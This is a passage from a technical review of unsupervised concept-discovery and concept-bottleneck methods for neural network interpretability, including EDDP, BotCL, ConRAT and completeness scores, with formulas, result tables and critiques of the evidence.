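where α_i is the amount of concept i, s_i is the direction along which the network writes that concept, and c is a constant offset. The detector's reading direction w_i should respond to concept i alone.

The earlier example with "car" and "red" shows why the difference matters. The network writes car along (1, 0) and red along (0.6, 0.8), and the car detector reads along (0.8, −0.6). A patch with 2.5 units of car and no red is (2.5, 0), and its car reading is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. Subtracting 2 units along the reading direction gives (0.9, 1.2). This brings the car reading to 0, but the patch now has 1.5 units of red. Subtracting 2.5 units along the writing direction instead gives (0, 0), which removes car without adding red.

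EDDP estimates each writing direction from the patches themselves:

ŝ_i = cov(x, w_i·x) / var(w_i·x)

This estimate measures how each coordinate of the patch changes as the reading for concept i goes up, using only patches on which the detector fires. Suppose half the patches have about 4 units of car and 1 of tree, the other half have 1 and 4, and the network encodes the two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Over all patches, tree goes down as car goes up, so the estimated direction for car is (1, −1), or "car minus tree". Among the car patches alone, the two amounts should vary independently, which gives (1, 0). This independence is an explicit assumption of the paper, and it would fail for concepts whose amounts rise together, such as wheel and tyre.

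An additional loss pushes each reading direction to be perpendicular to the writing directions of all other concepts. The reading directions can be at any angle to one another.

To check the estimates on real networks, the researchers used activation maximisation, which alters an image's pixels to strengthen a chosen response. They applied it to images on which a detector fired, strengthening that detector's response, and recorded the direction in which the patches' representations moved. They tested 100 randomly chosen detectors with an IoU above 0.04 on each of two networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet. About 90% of the writing directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the observed movement, meaning an angle of less than 46 degrees. Unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so the estimates are informative, though not exact.

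### A firing ceiling and harder limits

EDDP drops the rescaling that protected UIBE against complete collapse and gives every detector its own threshold and margin. It instead protects against this collapse with a new loss, the excessively active classifier loss, which penalises any detector that fires on more than a maximum number of patches.

On ResNet18, the ceiling is 50,000 patches, or about 1,020 images' worth. This is 125 times the floor of 400 patches, so detectors can differ widely in how often they fire. The floors for 512 detectors add up to about 205,000 patches, or 7% of the roughly 3.1 million patches in Broden, compared with 90% at UIBE's highest setting.

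The ceiling on firing also has a drawback, because it makes near-duplicate names unavoidable for common concepts, even if each detector responds to different patches. If the average colour in Broden fills a tenth of each of its 59,250 images, it covers about 5,900 images' worth of patches, and at least six detectors would have to share it.

EDDP also replaces UIBE's sparsity loss with a focal version, which gives more weight to the patches that are hardest to describe with few detectors and less to those that one detector already describes well.

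Many of these losses conflict. A wide margin, for example, makes it harder for outputs to be close to 1. EDDP therefore gives most losses a target instead of a weight.

| Loss | Target |
|---|---|
| Maximum activation | At most 0.8 |
| Inactive classifier (floor) | 0 |
| Excessively active classifier (ceiling) | 0 |
| Maximum margin | At most 5 or 6, depending on the network |
| Reading directions perpendicular to other concepts' writing directions | At most 0.01 |

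Training minimises focal sparsity and a loss tied to the network's predictions, and it penalises any other loss more heavily when that loss misses its target. In UIBE, a detector could stay below the floor if the other losses fell enough to compensate. Here the loss that enforces the floor has a target of 0, which rules out that trade-off if training succeeds.

A target such as "no detector below 400 patches" is easier to understand than a weight of 4.8, but using targets doesn't remove the need for tuning. The two losses without targets still have weights, 2.6 and 0.25, which are the values found by CBE's label-based search for ResNet18's sparsity and classifier losses. Lowering the margin target from 5, the value used for the main results, to 4 raised S2 from 16.5 to 23.0 on EfficientNet for one version of the method, but made almost no difference on ResNet18.

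### Making every concept ambiguous

EDDP links concepts to predictions through uncertainty region alignment, which revises the idea behind CBE's classifier loss. CBE removes the concepts that a patch shows and leaves the absent ones unchanged, but the network may also use a confident "no tree". EDDP therefore moves each patch to a point where every detector is exactly undecided, with w_i·x′ = b_i for all i. The patch that was 2 units past the threshold for "car" and 3 units short for "tree" now ends exactly at both thresholds. As in CBE, the loss rewards even class probabilities at the new point.

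There are usually many such points, and the two versions of EDDP choose between them differently. The unconstrained version takes the nearest one. The constrained version may change a patch only along the writing directions:

x′ = x − Ŝ(WᵀŜ)⁺(Wᵀx − b)

The columns of W are the reading directions, the columns of Ŝ are the writing directions, and ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts like division for matrices. Only the constrained version includes the loss that makes each reading direction perpendicular to the writing directions of other pairs. In practice, training moves each patch only a random 10% to 50% of the way, because the researchers found this worked better.

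### A synthetic test with known concepts

Nobody knows the true directions in real networks, so the experiment used a small artificial problem with three concepts and two noise directions in an eight-dimensional space. Each image had two patches, each patch showed one concept, and each of the three classes was a different pair of concepts. The amount of a concept was between 2.75 and 5 when it was present and between 0 and 2.25 when it was absent. A small classifier learned to recognise the classes with 96% accuracy.

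EDDP recovered all three concepts. Each detector had an IoU of 1.0 with one concept and 0 with the others, and the learned writing directions aligned with the true ones. Without the loss that separates reading from writing, the detectors still found the right patches. However, the typical error in the estimated amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31, and the writing directions were less accurate.

The settings made the problem easier than it looks. The experiment used exactly three detectors and set τ to 1, so each detector had to fire on at least a third of the patches. Each concept in this dataset appears on exactly a third of the patches, so the required minimum matched the true frequency of every concept. A single minimum cannot do this when concepts differ in frequency, as "black" and "greenhouse" do.

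Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs does not test other methods on this problem. It argues that NMF must fail because the true writing directions have negative entries, and that PCA must fail because those directions are not perpendicular. Both arguments are sound, but they show only that the problem violates the assumptions of NMF and PCA. The problem satisfies all of EDDP's assumptions, so the test shows that the losses can find the right solution when one exists in the form EDDP assumes.

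### What each change does on ResNet18

The coverage score measures how many patches the detectors reach, and the redundancy score measures how many detectors fire on each patch. Redundancy equals the sum of the detectors' firing rates. It does not measure near-duplicates, since two wheel detectors that fire on different wheels add no more to it than one detector that fires on all of them.

The following comparison uses ResNet18 with 448 detectors. The first row is UIBE trained with targets, and each later row adds one change to the row above it.

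| Version | Coverage | Redundancy | Precision | Recall | Mean IoU | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions | 0.89 | 2.25 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 54.28 | 26.40 |
| Free directions | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 40.92 | 19.10 |
| + focal sparsity | 0.83 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 39.26 | 25.36 |
| + firing ceiling | 0.85 | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 47.14 | 29.00 |
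| + unconstrained alignment | 0.86 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 47.50 | 32.07 |

Removing the right-angle constraint also halved redundancy. Focal sparsity restored most of the lost variety without raising S1, so the detectors repeated one another's names less. The ceiling raised both scores, probably because a detector held below its maximum leaves patches for others to detect. The rise in redundancy from 1.13 to 1.29 is consistent with this explanation.

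The final version has more variety and much higher precision than the perpendicular one, but its S1, recall and mean IoU are still lower than in the first row. The better choice depends on whether the user wants many concepts or good coverage of each. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so a difference as small as that between 39.26 and 40.92 may be due to chance.

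Every row includes the floor, so the table provides no evidence about its effect. The floor's level may also differ between rows. The group's first training stage, with perpendicular directions, follows CBE's settings, whose floor is more than ten times the 400 patches used in the later stages. Part of the change between the first two rows could therefore come from lowering the floor. The appendices to *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* vary the margin, remove the loss between reading and writing directions, and compare EDDP with its predecessors, but none of these tests removes the floor. The evidence for having a floor is still the comparison in the original UIBE work.

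The case for free directions is weaker on other networks. The next table compares perpendicular and free directions, both with unconstrained alignment. The free directions also have focal sparsity and the ceiling.

| Network | S1, perpendicular | S1, free | S2, perpendicular | S2, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 54.56 | 47.50 | 26.06 | 32.07 |
| EfficientNet | 52.94 | 31.36 | 16.38 | 16.54 |
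| ResNet50 | 137.76 | 162.86 | 33.00 | 34.17 |

On EfficientNet, dropping the orthogonality requirement lowered S1 by 41% and barely increased variety. On ResNet50, both scores rose slightly or moderately, and on ResNet18 one rose while the other fell.

Neither the revised link to predictions, unconstrained alignment, nor the ceiling explains the improvement on both networks. On ResNet50, replacing only CBE's classifier loss with unconstrained alignment raised S2 from 26.94 to 33.02. The other changes in EDDP added just 0.02 to S2, though they also raised S1 from 158.76 to 209.20. On ResNet18, the same replacement barely changed S2, from 31.53 to 32.16, while the other changes raised it to 37.78 and lowered S1 from 67.30 to 52.51.

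### Five networks against PCA, NMF and raw neurons

The widest test of EDDP covers five image networks. ResNet18 classifies scenes, ResNet50 classifies actions, and EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG16 classify ImageNet photographs. Each table cell gives the detectors' mean precision, then S2. EDDP, NMF and PCA have seven directions for every eight dimensions. The raw neurons have one direction per dimension, which gives them a slight advantage on S2. EfficientNet produces negative activations, so NMF does not apply to it.

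| Network | EDDP, unconstrained | NMF | Raw neurons | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.83 / 32.1 | 0.67 / 18.2 | 0.69 / 18.7 | 0.25 / 5.6 |
| EfficientNet | 0.76 / 16.5 | – | 0.56 / 7.1 | 0.28 / 2.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.86 / 25.8 | 0.60 / 15.9 | 0.58 / 14.3 | 0.28 / 4.1 |
| VGG16 | 0.59 / 10.3 | 0.62 / 9.9 | 0.58 / 10.3 | 0.28 / 3.1 |
| ResNet50 | 0.78 / 34.2 | 0.57 / 19.0 | 0.47 / 16.6 | 0.16 / 3.6 |

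EDDP clearly leads on four networks but is level with NMF and the raw neurons on VGG16. Its detectors on VGG16 match 76 distinct names with an IoU above 0.04, slightly fewer than NMF's 82. Of EDDP's 333 detectors above that threshold, 237 share 13 names of object parts, or about 18 detectors per name.

EDDP also covers 84% to 90% of patches, compared with 42% to 64% for NMF. Its redundancy is 1.3 to 3.0, compared with 8.9 to 36 for PCA. These two scores are weaker evidence about the directions than they seem, because the baselines have no learned thresholds. NMF and the raw neurons use Network Dissection's 0.5% rule. With 2,048 neurons, that rule implies a redundancy of about 10, and the score on Inception-v3 is 10.3. For PCA, the researchers describe a cut-off at the top 20%, but the redundancy scores correspond to a firing rate of about 2%.

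Average precision allows a fairer comparison because it measures how well a detector ranks patches, regardless of its threshold. EDDP scored higher than NMF on ResNet18 (0.53 vs. 0.43), Inception-v3 (0.58 vs. 0.32) and ResNet50 (0.40 vs. 0.30), but not on VGG16 (0.30 vs. 0.31). EDDP's lead on the other three networks therefore comes at least partly from better directions.

On EfficientNet, PCA had a higher S1 than EDDP (42.3 compared with 31.4) but a far lower S2. Most EDDP detectors on this network are also weak. Even in a full-sized basis, only 313 of 1,280 reached an IoU of 0.04. The researchers show examples of detectors below this threshold that seem to respond to one concept. This is possible, since Broden may lack the right label or the concept may be common, but a few examples are not enough to tell how many of the other 967 detectors do the same.

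The baseline here is a single factorisation of all of Broden's images, with nearly as many concepts as neurons, so these results are not evidence against ICE or CRAFT, which factorise one class at a time. The group also did not test sparse autoencoders or vision transformers.

The researchers didn't have people judge the detectors. They count Broden's labels as an indirect human judgement, and for concepts without labels they used CLIP to measure how similar each detector's top image crops are. EDDP's crops were more alike than the baselines' on all five networks, including VGG16. So on VGG16 its detectors may be more coherent than their precision suggests, or CLIP's scores may reflect similarities that people wouldn't name.

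### Influence on predictions

A concept helps explain a classifier only if it affects the classifier's predictions. The researchers measured this by moving an image's representation a fixed distance along a concept's writing direction and checking whether each class's score rose or fell. A concept that always moves a class's score the same way gets a sensitivity of 1 or −1 for that class. The table gives the average absolute sensitivity over all concepts and classes, for the same basis sizes as above.

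| Network | EDDP, unconstrained | EDDP, constrained | NMF | Raw neurons | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet | 0.94 | 0.94 | – | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

EDDP usually has the lowest influence, despite its link to predictions. The gap is large only on ResNet18, and on VGG16 EDDP comes first. The researchers suggest that a direction mixing several concepts affects many classes, whereas a direction for a single concept affects only a few. Averaging over all classes would then give low scores to the concepts that people find easiest to use. That is plausible, but the measure has another weakness: it counts only whether a score rises or falls, so a concept that shifts every class score slightly but consistently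 looks highly influential.

The number of directions that significantly affect at least one class doesn't depend on an average. On ResNet50, 370 of 1,792 directions had such an effect without alignment, 393 with the unconstrained version and 1,353 with the full constrained version. On EfficientNet, the counts were 93, 107 and 673 out of 1,120. These large increases aren't due to constrained alignment alone, since combining unconstrained alignment with the loss between reading and writing directions gave 1,676 on ResNet50 and 668 on EfficientNet. On ResNet18, the counts stayed near 300 of 448 with every choice of losses.

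The researchers also compared their writing directions with ones estimated from labels, on ResNet18. For each pair of concept and class, they checked whether the supervised direction had more influence than every learned direction with the same name. It did in 34% of pairs, below their threshold of 50%, so they conclude that the learned directions are more influential. That threshold is a little too high, because when two learned directions share a name, the supervised one has only a one-in-three chance of ranking first if all three are equally influential. Still, most names have only one or two learned directions, so the supervised directions do not appear to be more influential.

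A more direct demonstration comes from a small network trained to tell chess bishops, knights and rooks apart. Half of the rook images in the training set had the word "rook" printed on them, and the network learned to rely on the word. Its accuracy was 93% on clean test images but 34% when every test image carried the word, because it classified them all as rooks. With six directions, EDDP found a detector for the word with an IoU of 0.85, without any information about the word. Subtracting the matching writing direction wherever that detector fired raised accuracy on the marked images to 65% and left it at 92% on clean ones.

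Subtracting the reading direction instead brought no improvement, and neither did nine of ten random directions. This result is better evidence for the distinction between reading and writing directions than any of the scores, but it comes from a toy case with 210 images. The researchers also report that six directions worked but don't show how often other numbers of directions did.

EDDP can also break down a single prediction into contributions from individual concepts. A concept's contribution is how strongly the class score responds to the concept's writing direction, multiplied by how much more of the concept the image contains than an artificial image for which the network's prediction is uncertain. For a photograph that ResNet18 classified as a baseball field, the largest contributions came from detectors for a batter's box and a baseball stadium, and from the absence of a train and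 a forest road. The breakdown left only 0.28 of the class score of 19.7 unexplained.

The individual contributions are less certain than that small remainder suggests. The method adds a correction to each contribution because the directions never meet their conditions exactly. For at least eight concepts in this example, including sky, wall and train, the correction changed the sign, so that a concept switched from counting for the prediction to counting against it, or the reverse. Several of these contributions were close to zero, where the sign means little. But the sign also changed for train, and "the absence of a train" is one of the four main reasons given for the prediction.

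### Missed examples

The second drawback is low recall. On ResNet18, recall was 0.20 for EDDP and 0.60 for detectors trained from labels, at similar precision. EDDP therefore misses many of the concepts in an image, so its failure to detect a concept is almost no evidence that the concept is absent, though its positive detections are still useful.

Strict sparsity probably causes some of this. On average, 3.1 of the 269 supervised detectors fire on each patch, compared with 1.3 of EDDP's 512. If the labels are reliable, a typical patch contains more concepts than EDDP detects. Using labels to reset the thresholds cut precision from 0.81 to 0.60 but raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.29 to 0.49.

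The supervised detectors' F1 score is 0.68, so better thresholds close only about half of the gap. Average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, is 0.47 for EDDP and 0.77 for the supervised detectors, so much of the difference must come from the directions. Some directions may cover only part of a concept, such as one kind of car. Lowering the threshold enough to detect the rest of the concept would also let in patches that show something else.

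## BotCL and ConRAT: penalising concepts that resemble each other

BotCL and ConRAT learn their concepts while they learn to classify, whereas UIBE, CBE and EDDP search for concepts in an already trained network. In BotCL and ConRAT, each class score is a sum of contributions from the concepts, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to a prediction without testing whether the network relies on it. But a classifier can be accurate even if several of its concepts detect the same thing, so both models penalise similarity between concepts.

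### How BotCL learns its concepts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, introduced BotCL, short for Bottleneck Concept Learner. It starts from the usual grid of patch vectors, F, and learns one vector for each of k concepts. By comparing concept κ's vector with the patch at position m, it computes an attention value a_κm between 0 and 1. The concept's activation for the whole image is

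t_κ = tanh(Σ_m a_κm)

A total attention of 0 gives an activation of 0, a total of 0.5 gives 0.46, and a total of 2 gives 0.96. The class scores are Wt, where W is a matrix of learned weights. If "yellow head" has an activation of 1 and a weight of 3 for some bird species, it adds 3 to that species' score. Activations are never negative, but weights can be, so a concept can lower a class's score.

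Besides the classification loss, BotCL has a quantisation loss that pushes activations towards 0 or 1, and a contrastive loss that also uses the class labels. The contrastive loss rescales the activations to t̂ = 2t − 1, so that an absent concept counts as −1 and a present one as 1. It is lower when t̂·t̂′ is high for two images of the same class and low for two images of different classes. For images such as handwritten digits, where position matters, a second version of BotCL replaces the contrastive loss with a loss for reconstructing the image from t.

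Two further losses compare what the concepts attend to. The feature v_κ = F·a_κ adds up the patch vectors of an image, weighted by attention. With "sim" for cosine similarity, the losses are

l_con = −(1/k) Σ_κ (average of sim(v_κ, v′_κ) over pairs of images that show concept κ)

l_dis = Σ_{κ≠κ′} sim(v̄_κ, v̄_κ′) / (k(k − 1))

The consistency loss, l_con, makes each concept look alike from image to image. The distinctiveness loss, l_dis, makes concepts look different from one another. It uses v̄_κ, the sum of a concept's features over the images that show it. An image counts as showing a concept if the concept's activation in that image is above its average in the mini-batch, the small set of images used for one training step.

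### What the losses do to unused concepts

If no image in a mini-batch shows a concept, BotCL leaves that concept out of the distinctiveness loss. This is reasonable, since there is nothing to compare, but it means that leaving a concept unused can lower the loss. Suppose there are four concepts and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, so the loss is 0.5. If one concept goes unused, the loss falls to 0.25, because the sum has half as many terms and the divisor stays the same.

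The average similarity of k vectors cannot fall below −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.02 for 50 concepts, so an inactive concept, which adds nothing to the distinctiveness loss, scores almost as well as a perfectly distinct one. The consistency loss favours active concepts, but only slightly. With 50 concepts and Wang and colleagues' weights of 0.01 for consistency and 0.05 for distinctiveness, a perfectly consistent concept lowers the total loss by 0.0002 through the consistency term and raises it by 0.002 times its average similarity to the others through the distinctiveness term. Being active therefore reduces the weighted sum of these two losses only if that similarity is below 0.1.

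Training is unlikely to push concepts into disuse in this way, because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. A concept whose activations are shrinking therefore incurs the full penalty until they reach zero on every image. After that, neither loss helps revive it, and the quantisation loss is already at its minimum for that concept.

The contrastive loss discourages dead concepts. A concept that is always absent adds (−1)·(−1) = 1 to t̂·t̂′ for every pair of images, and so does one that is always present. A concept that is present in some classes and absent from others still adds 1 for pairs from the same class but adds −1 for many pairs from different classes, which lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues do not count unused concepts in their main results, but they report that training tends to fail when k is large and list the need to tune k for each dataset as a limitation.

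### BotCL's accuracy and user study

The table gives classification accuracy with 20 concepts for the MNIST digits, 15 for the synthetic shapes and 50 for the other two datasets. SENN is an earlier self-explaining model that learns concepts by reconstructing images, and ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with learned examples.

| Model | CUB200 (birds) | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic shapes |
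|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73.1% | 78.6% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| SENN | 64.2% | 67.3% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5% | 75.2% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3% | 72.0% | 98.3% | 78.5% |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0% | 79.5% | 98.0% | 99.8% |

The contrastive version matches an ordinary classifier on these datasets, but its accuracy suffers beyond 200 classes. The activations also carry more information than whether a concept is present. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues raised the weight of the quantisation loss, and they suggest that BotCL uses intermediate values to encode properties such as the area a concept covers. Reading the explanation as a list of present concepts would miss that information.

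Changing the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses hardly affected accuracy on CUB200 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped slightly on CUB200 when the weights were zero, and training failed when they were large. The contrastive loss almost always improved accuracy. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether the distinctiveness loss improves the concepts, because a model with two identical concepts can be just as accurate.

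The synthetic images are more informative because their true concepts are known to be the five shapes that determine the classes. BotCL's concepts covered their matching shapes better than k-means clusters did (0.925 against 0.816) and differed more from one another (0.452 against 0.272). But they had lower purity (0.744 against 0.978), since one concept often covered several shapes. A distinctiveness loss does not prevent this, because a detector for crosses and circles is quite different from a detector for squares and triangles even though neither is monosemantic.

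In the user study, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw images with a concept's attention highlighted and chose phrases to describe it, or answered "none of them". Twenty participants assessed each MNIST concept and 30 assessed each CUB200 concept. In the table, "described" is the share of answers other than "none of them", and "agreement" is how often two people gave exactly the same answer. "Overlap" measures how similar the answers were for different concepts, so lower is better.

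| Dataset | Highlighted regions | Described | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Marked by the researchers | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.071 |
| MNIST | BotCL | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.199 |
| MNIST | Random scribbles | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.438 |
| CUB200 | Marked by the researchers | 0.949 | 0.595 | 0.512 |
| CUB200 | BotCL | 0.874 | 0.530 | 0.549 |
| CUB200 | Random scribbles | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.574 |

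People could usually describe BotCL's concepts, and on CUB200 they agreed about them nearly as often as about hand-marked regions. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the concepts are mutually distinct. The MNIST scores support this, but on CUB200 BotCL's overlap is close to that of random scribbles. The overlap for hand-marked regions is not much lower, so the measure may be too coarse for birds. Participants never saw concepts trained without the distinctiveness loss, so the study cannot show what the loss contributes.

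### ConRAT: different excerpts from the same review

*Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) introduces ConRAT, which applies similar penalties to text. Its main test uses beer reviews, which discuss appearance, aroma, palate, taste and an overall impression. The only training label is whether the overall rating is positive or negative. For each of K concepts, the model picks an excerpt of ℓ consecutive words, and a selector marks the concept as present (1) or absent (0). The prediction is a weighted sum over the concepts marked present.

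The overlap penalty discourages the model from picking the same words twice:

L_overlap = ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²

Row i of M has a 1 for each word in excerpt i and a 0 for every other word. An off-diagonal entry of MMᵀ counts the words that two excerpts share. A diagonal entry is normally ℓ, which the formula subtracts. For two ten-word excerpts, the penalty is 4² + 4² = 32 if they share four words and 10² + 10² = 200 if they are identical.

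Two excerpts, such as "lovely hoppy smell" and "the aroma is great", can make the same point without sharing any words. The diversity penalty therefore averages the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the excerpts.

Both ConRAT penalties ignore the presence scores. If they counted only the concepts marked present, the model could avoid both by marking a single concept in every review. It would then be an ordinary rationale model, which justifies each prediction with one excerpt. BotCL, by contrast, drops absent concepts from its loss. The drawback of ConRAT's choice is that the model must find K different excerpts even in a review that discusses only two aspects. It also doesn't guarantee that the selector ever uses a given concept, since only the prediction loss encourages that.

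Antognini and Faltings removed one component at a time from a model with five concepts and ten-word excerpts. Precision, recall and F1 measure how well the excerpts match human annotations of the five aspects. The teacher is a separate model that reads the whole review, and ConRAT learns to match its outputs.

| Version | Sentiment accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 89.6% | 47.6 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
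| No overlap penalty | 91.1% | 31.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| No diversity penalty | 90.9% | 34.5 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Every concept always present | 89.7% | 43.1 | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| No teacher | 86.5% | 45.3 | 19.7 | 27.0 |

Removing either penalty cut F1 by about a third and raised accuracy by more than a percentage point. This ablation is much better evidence for similarity penalties than BotCL's tests, because it measures agreement with human concepts and changes one thing at a time. It also shows why the penalties' weights should not be chosen by accuracy. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy to spurious correlations, though a model with fewer constraints might be more accurate anyway.

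Choosing more dissimilar concepts does not always improve results. With 20-word excerpts, the researchers trained 10 or 20 concepts and kept the five that overlapped least. F1 was 44.9 with 10 concepts but only 32.8 with 20. Twenty such excerpts contain 400 words and the average review has 184, so some overlap is unavoidable. The researchers also suggest that real beer aspects overlap, in which case the five most dissimilar concepts may not be the five that people would name.

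The strongest competitor, InvRAT, was trained on the ratings for each aspect, while ConRAT was not. ConRAT still had a higher average F1 with 20-word excerpts (44.9 against 34.8) and 10-word excerpts (28.0 against 25.5), but a lower one with 5-word excerpts (17.5 against 18.1). The researchers matched ConRAT's concepts to aspects by hand.

In the human evaluation, Mechanical Turk workers saw only an excerpt and guessed both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive. Random guessing would get both right 10% of the time. The main test covered 5,000 excerpts, with 100 for each combination of five models, five aspects and two lengths. ConRAT had the highest success rate and InvRAT came second. Aroma and palate caused the most errors for every model, possibly because people confused them with taste. As with BotCL, the evaluation did not include a version without the penalties.

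### Completeness, and why duplicates survive an average

Similarity penalties say nothing about whether the concepts account for the model's behaviour. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for this, which applies to an already trained network. It first reduces each patch to its similarities with the concept directions, setting low values to zero. A small added network then tries to rebuild the original activations from these scores, and the rest of the classifier makes its prediction from the result. The completeness score is

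η = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If guessing gives 10%, the classifier 90% and the concepts 70%, η is 0.75.

The completeness score describes the whole set of concepts. Suppose a network answers "yes" when an odd number of m independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Knowing any m − 1 of them doesn't help predict the answer, so their completeness is 0, while all m together score 1. A high score also doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. Four concepts reached 0.97 for a film-review classifier, but a single concept meaning "positive review" could in principle score 1.

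Yeh and colleagues train the concepts for completeness and add two terms to the objective. One pulls each concept towards its most similar patches, and the other penalises the average of c_j·c_k over all pairs of concept directions. In a user study on synthetic images, participants identified all five true shapes from these concepts, compared with an average of 3.9 from PCA and 3.75 from k-means. Each method had only eight participants.

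The similarity penalty did not prevent duplicates. On photographs of 50 animal species, the researchers learned 70 concepts, then deleted 17 because their dot product with another concept exceeded 0.95. This happened partly because the penalty is averaged over all pairs of concepts. Seventy concepts form 4,830 ordered pairs, so two identical directions add only 2/4,830, or about 0.0004, to the average. With ConRAT's five concepts, two identical ones add 2/20, or 0.1. This kind of penalty therefore discourages a single pair of duplicates much less when there are many concepts, and less still in dictionaries with thousands of atoms.

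Completeness cannot detect the copies either. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, proved that

completeness error ≤ L × reconstruction error

Here the completeness error is the smallest error any function of the concepts can achieve in reproducing the model's outputs, and L limits how much the rest of the network can magnify a change in its activations. One way to reproduce the outputs is to rebuild the activations and run the rest of the network on them, so the completeness error can be no larger than the error from doing this. As with NMF, duplicating an atom need not change the reconstruction error, and so need not change this guarantee.

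### Completeness against separability

*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) extends Yeh and colleagues' method to detectors that flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Detection completeness measures how well such a detector still works on activations rebuilt from the concepts. Separability measures how much concept scores differ between inputs the detector accepts and inputs it flags, whereas BotCL's distinctiveness compares the concepts themselves.

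Choi and colleagues used the same 50 animal species as familiar inputs and photographs of places as unfamiliar ones. For MSP, a detector based on the classifier's confidence, Yeh and colleagues' concepts had a detection completeness of 0.774. Adding two loss terms that penalise errors in rebuilding the activations and the detector's scores raised it to 0.947, and adding a third term for separability raised it to 0.960. The table shows the effect of the third term on all five detectors, with the other two terms always included.

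| Detector | Detection completeness, off | On | Classification completeness, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.947 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| ODIN | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Generalized-ODIN | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Energy | 0.965 | 0.943 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Detection completeness fell only for Energy, and the same pattern held on two other sets of unfamiliar images. Yeh and colleagues' original score for the classifier fell slightly in every case. At the weight used here, separability does little harm and often helps.

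The trade-off is clearer at higher weights. In a test on the Energy detector with the other two terms off, a large separability weight lowered both detection completeness and coherency, which measures how closely a concept's best-matching patches fit its direction. At a weight of 75, coherency was 0.768. Choi and colleagues illustrate a concept with patches that score above 0.8, which would leave a person few examples for working out what the concept means. They did not run a user study.

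Choi and colleagues' extra terms also reduced duplication. In one example for the Energy detector, all 100 of their concepts remained after duplicates were removed, compared with 44 of Yeh and colleagues' 100. In another, the figures were 78 and 53. Both methods use the same similarity penalty, so the difference comes from the extra terms. Classifying the animals apparently took only about 50 directions, and the penalty was too weak to keep the rest of Yeh and colleagues' concepts distinct.

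### Newer tests

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, retested BotCL and SENN alongside their own model, LCBM. They matched each model's concepts to human labels and computed the average F1 score.

| Model | MNIST, odd or even | MNIST, addition | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | CUB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
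| BotCL, contrastive | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

SENN's concepts matched the labels better than BotCL's on all five datasets, although BotCL had been far more accurate on CUB200 in Wang and colleagues' tests. In a study of 72 people, participants were also up to 25% more accurate at spotting an image that did not belong when the concepts came from LCBM rather than BotCL.

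LCBM has no similarity penalty. It gives every concept a target firing rate of 0.2 and penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the concept's average probability in a batch and that target. The two distributions are in the opposite order from Ng's version, which makes the penalty on dead concepts much weaker. The penalty is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, for a concept that never fires, and ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, for one that always fires. Ng's penalty would be infinite in both cases.

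LCBM's lead is not evidence that firing rates work better than similarity penalties, because LCBM also passes its classifier a vector for each active concept, while BotCL passes one number. The vectors let a concept's weight change from image to image, which makes LCBM's predictions harder to explain from its concepts.

Other recent models differ in how much they rely on such penalties. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) presents a method for steering a language model's output towards named concepts, and removing its penalty on similarity between concepts lowered the main score from 1.015 to 0.932. The settings chosen in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), a concept model for text, give an orthogonality penalty a weight of just 0.003 and switch off a separate term for diverse use of the concepts.

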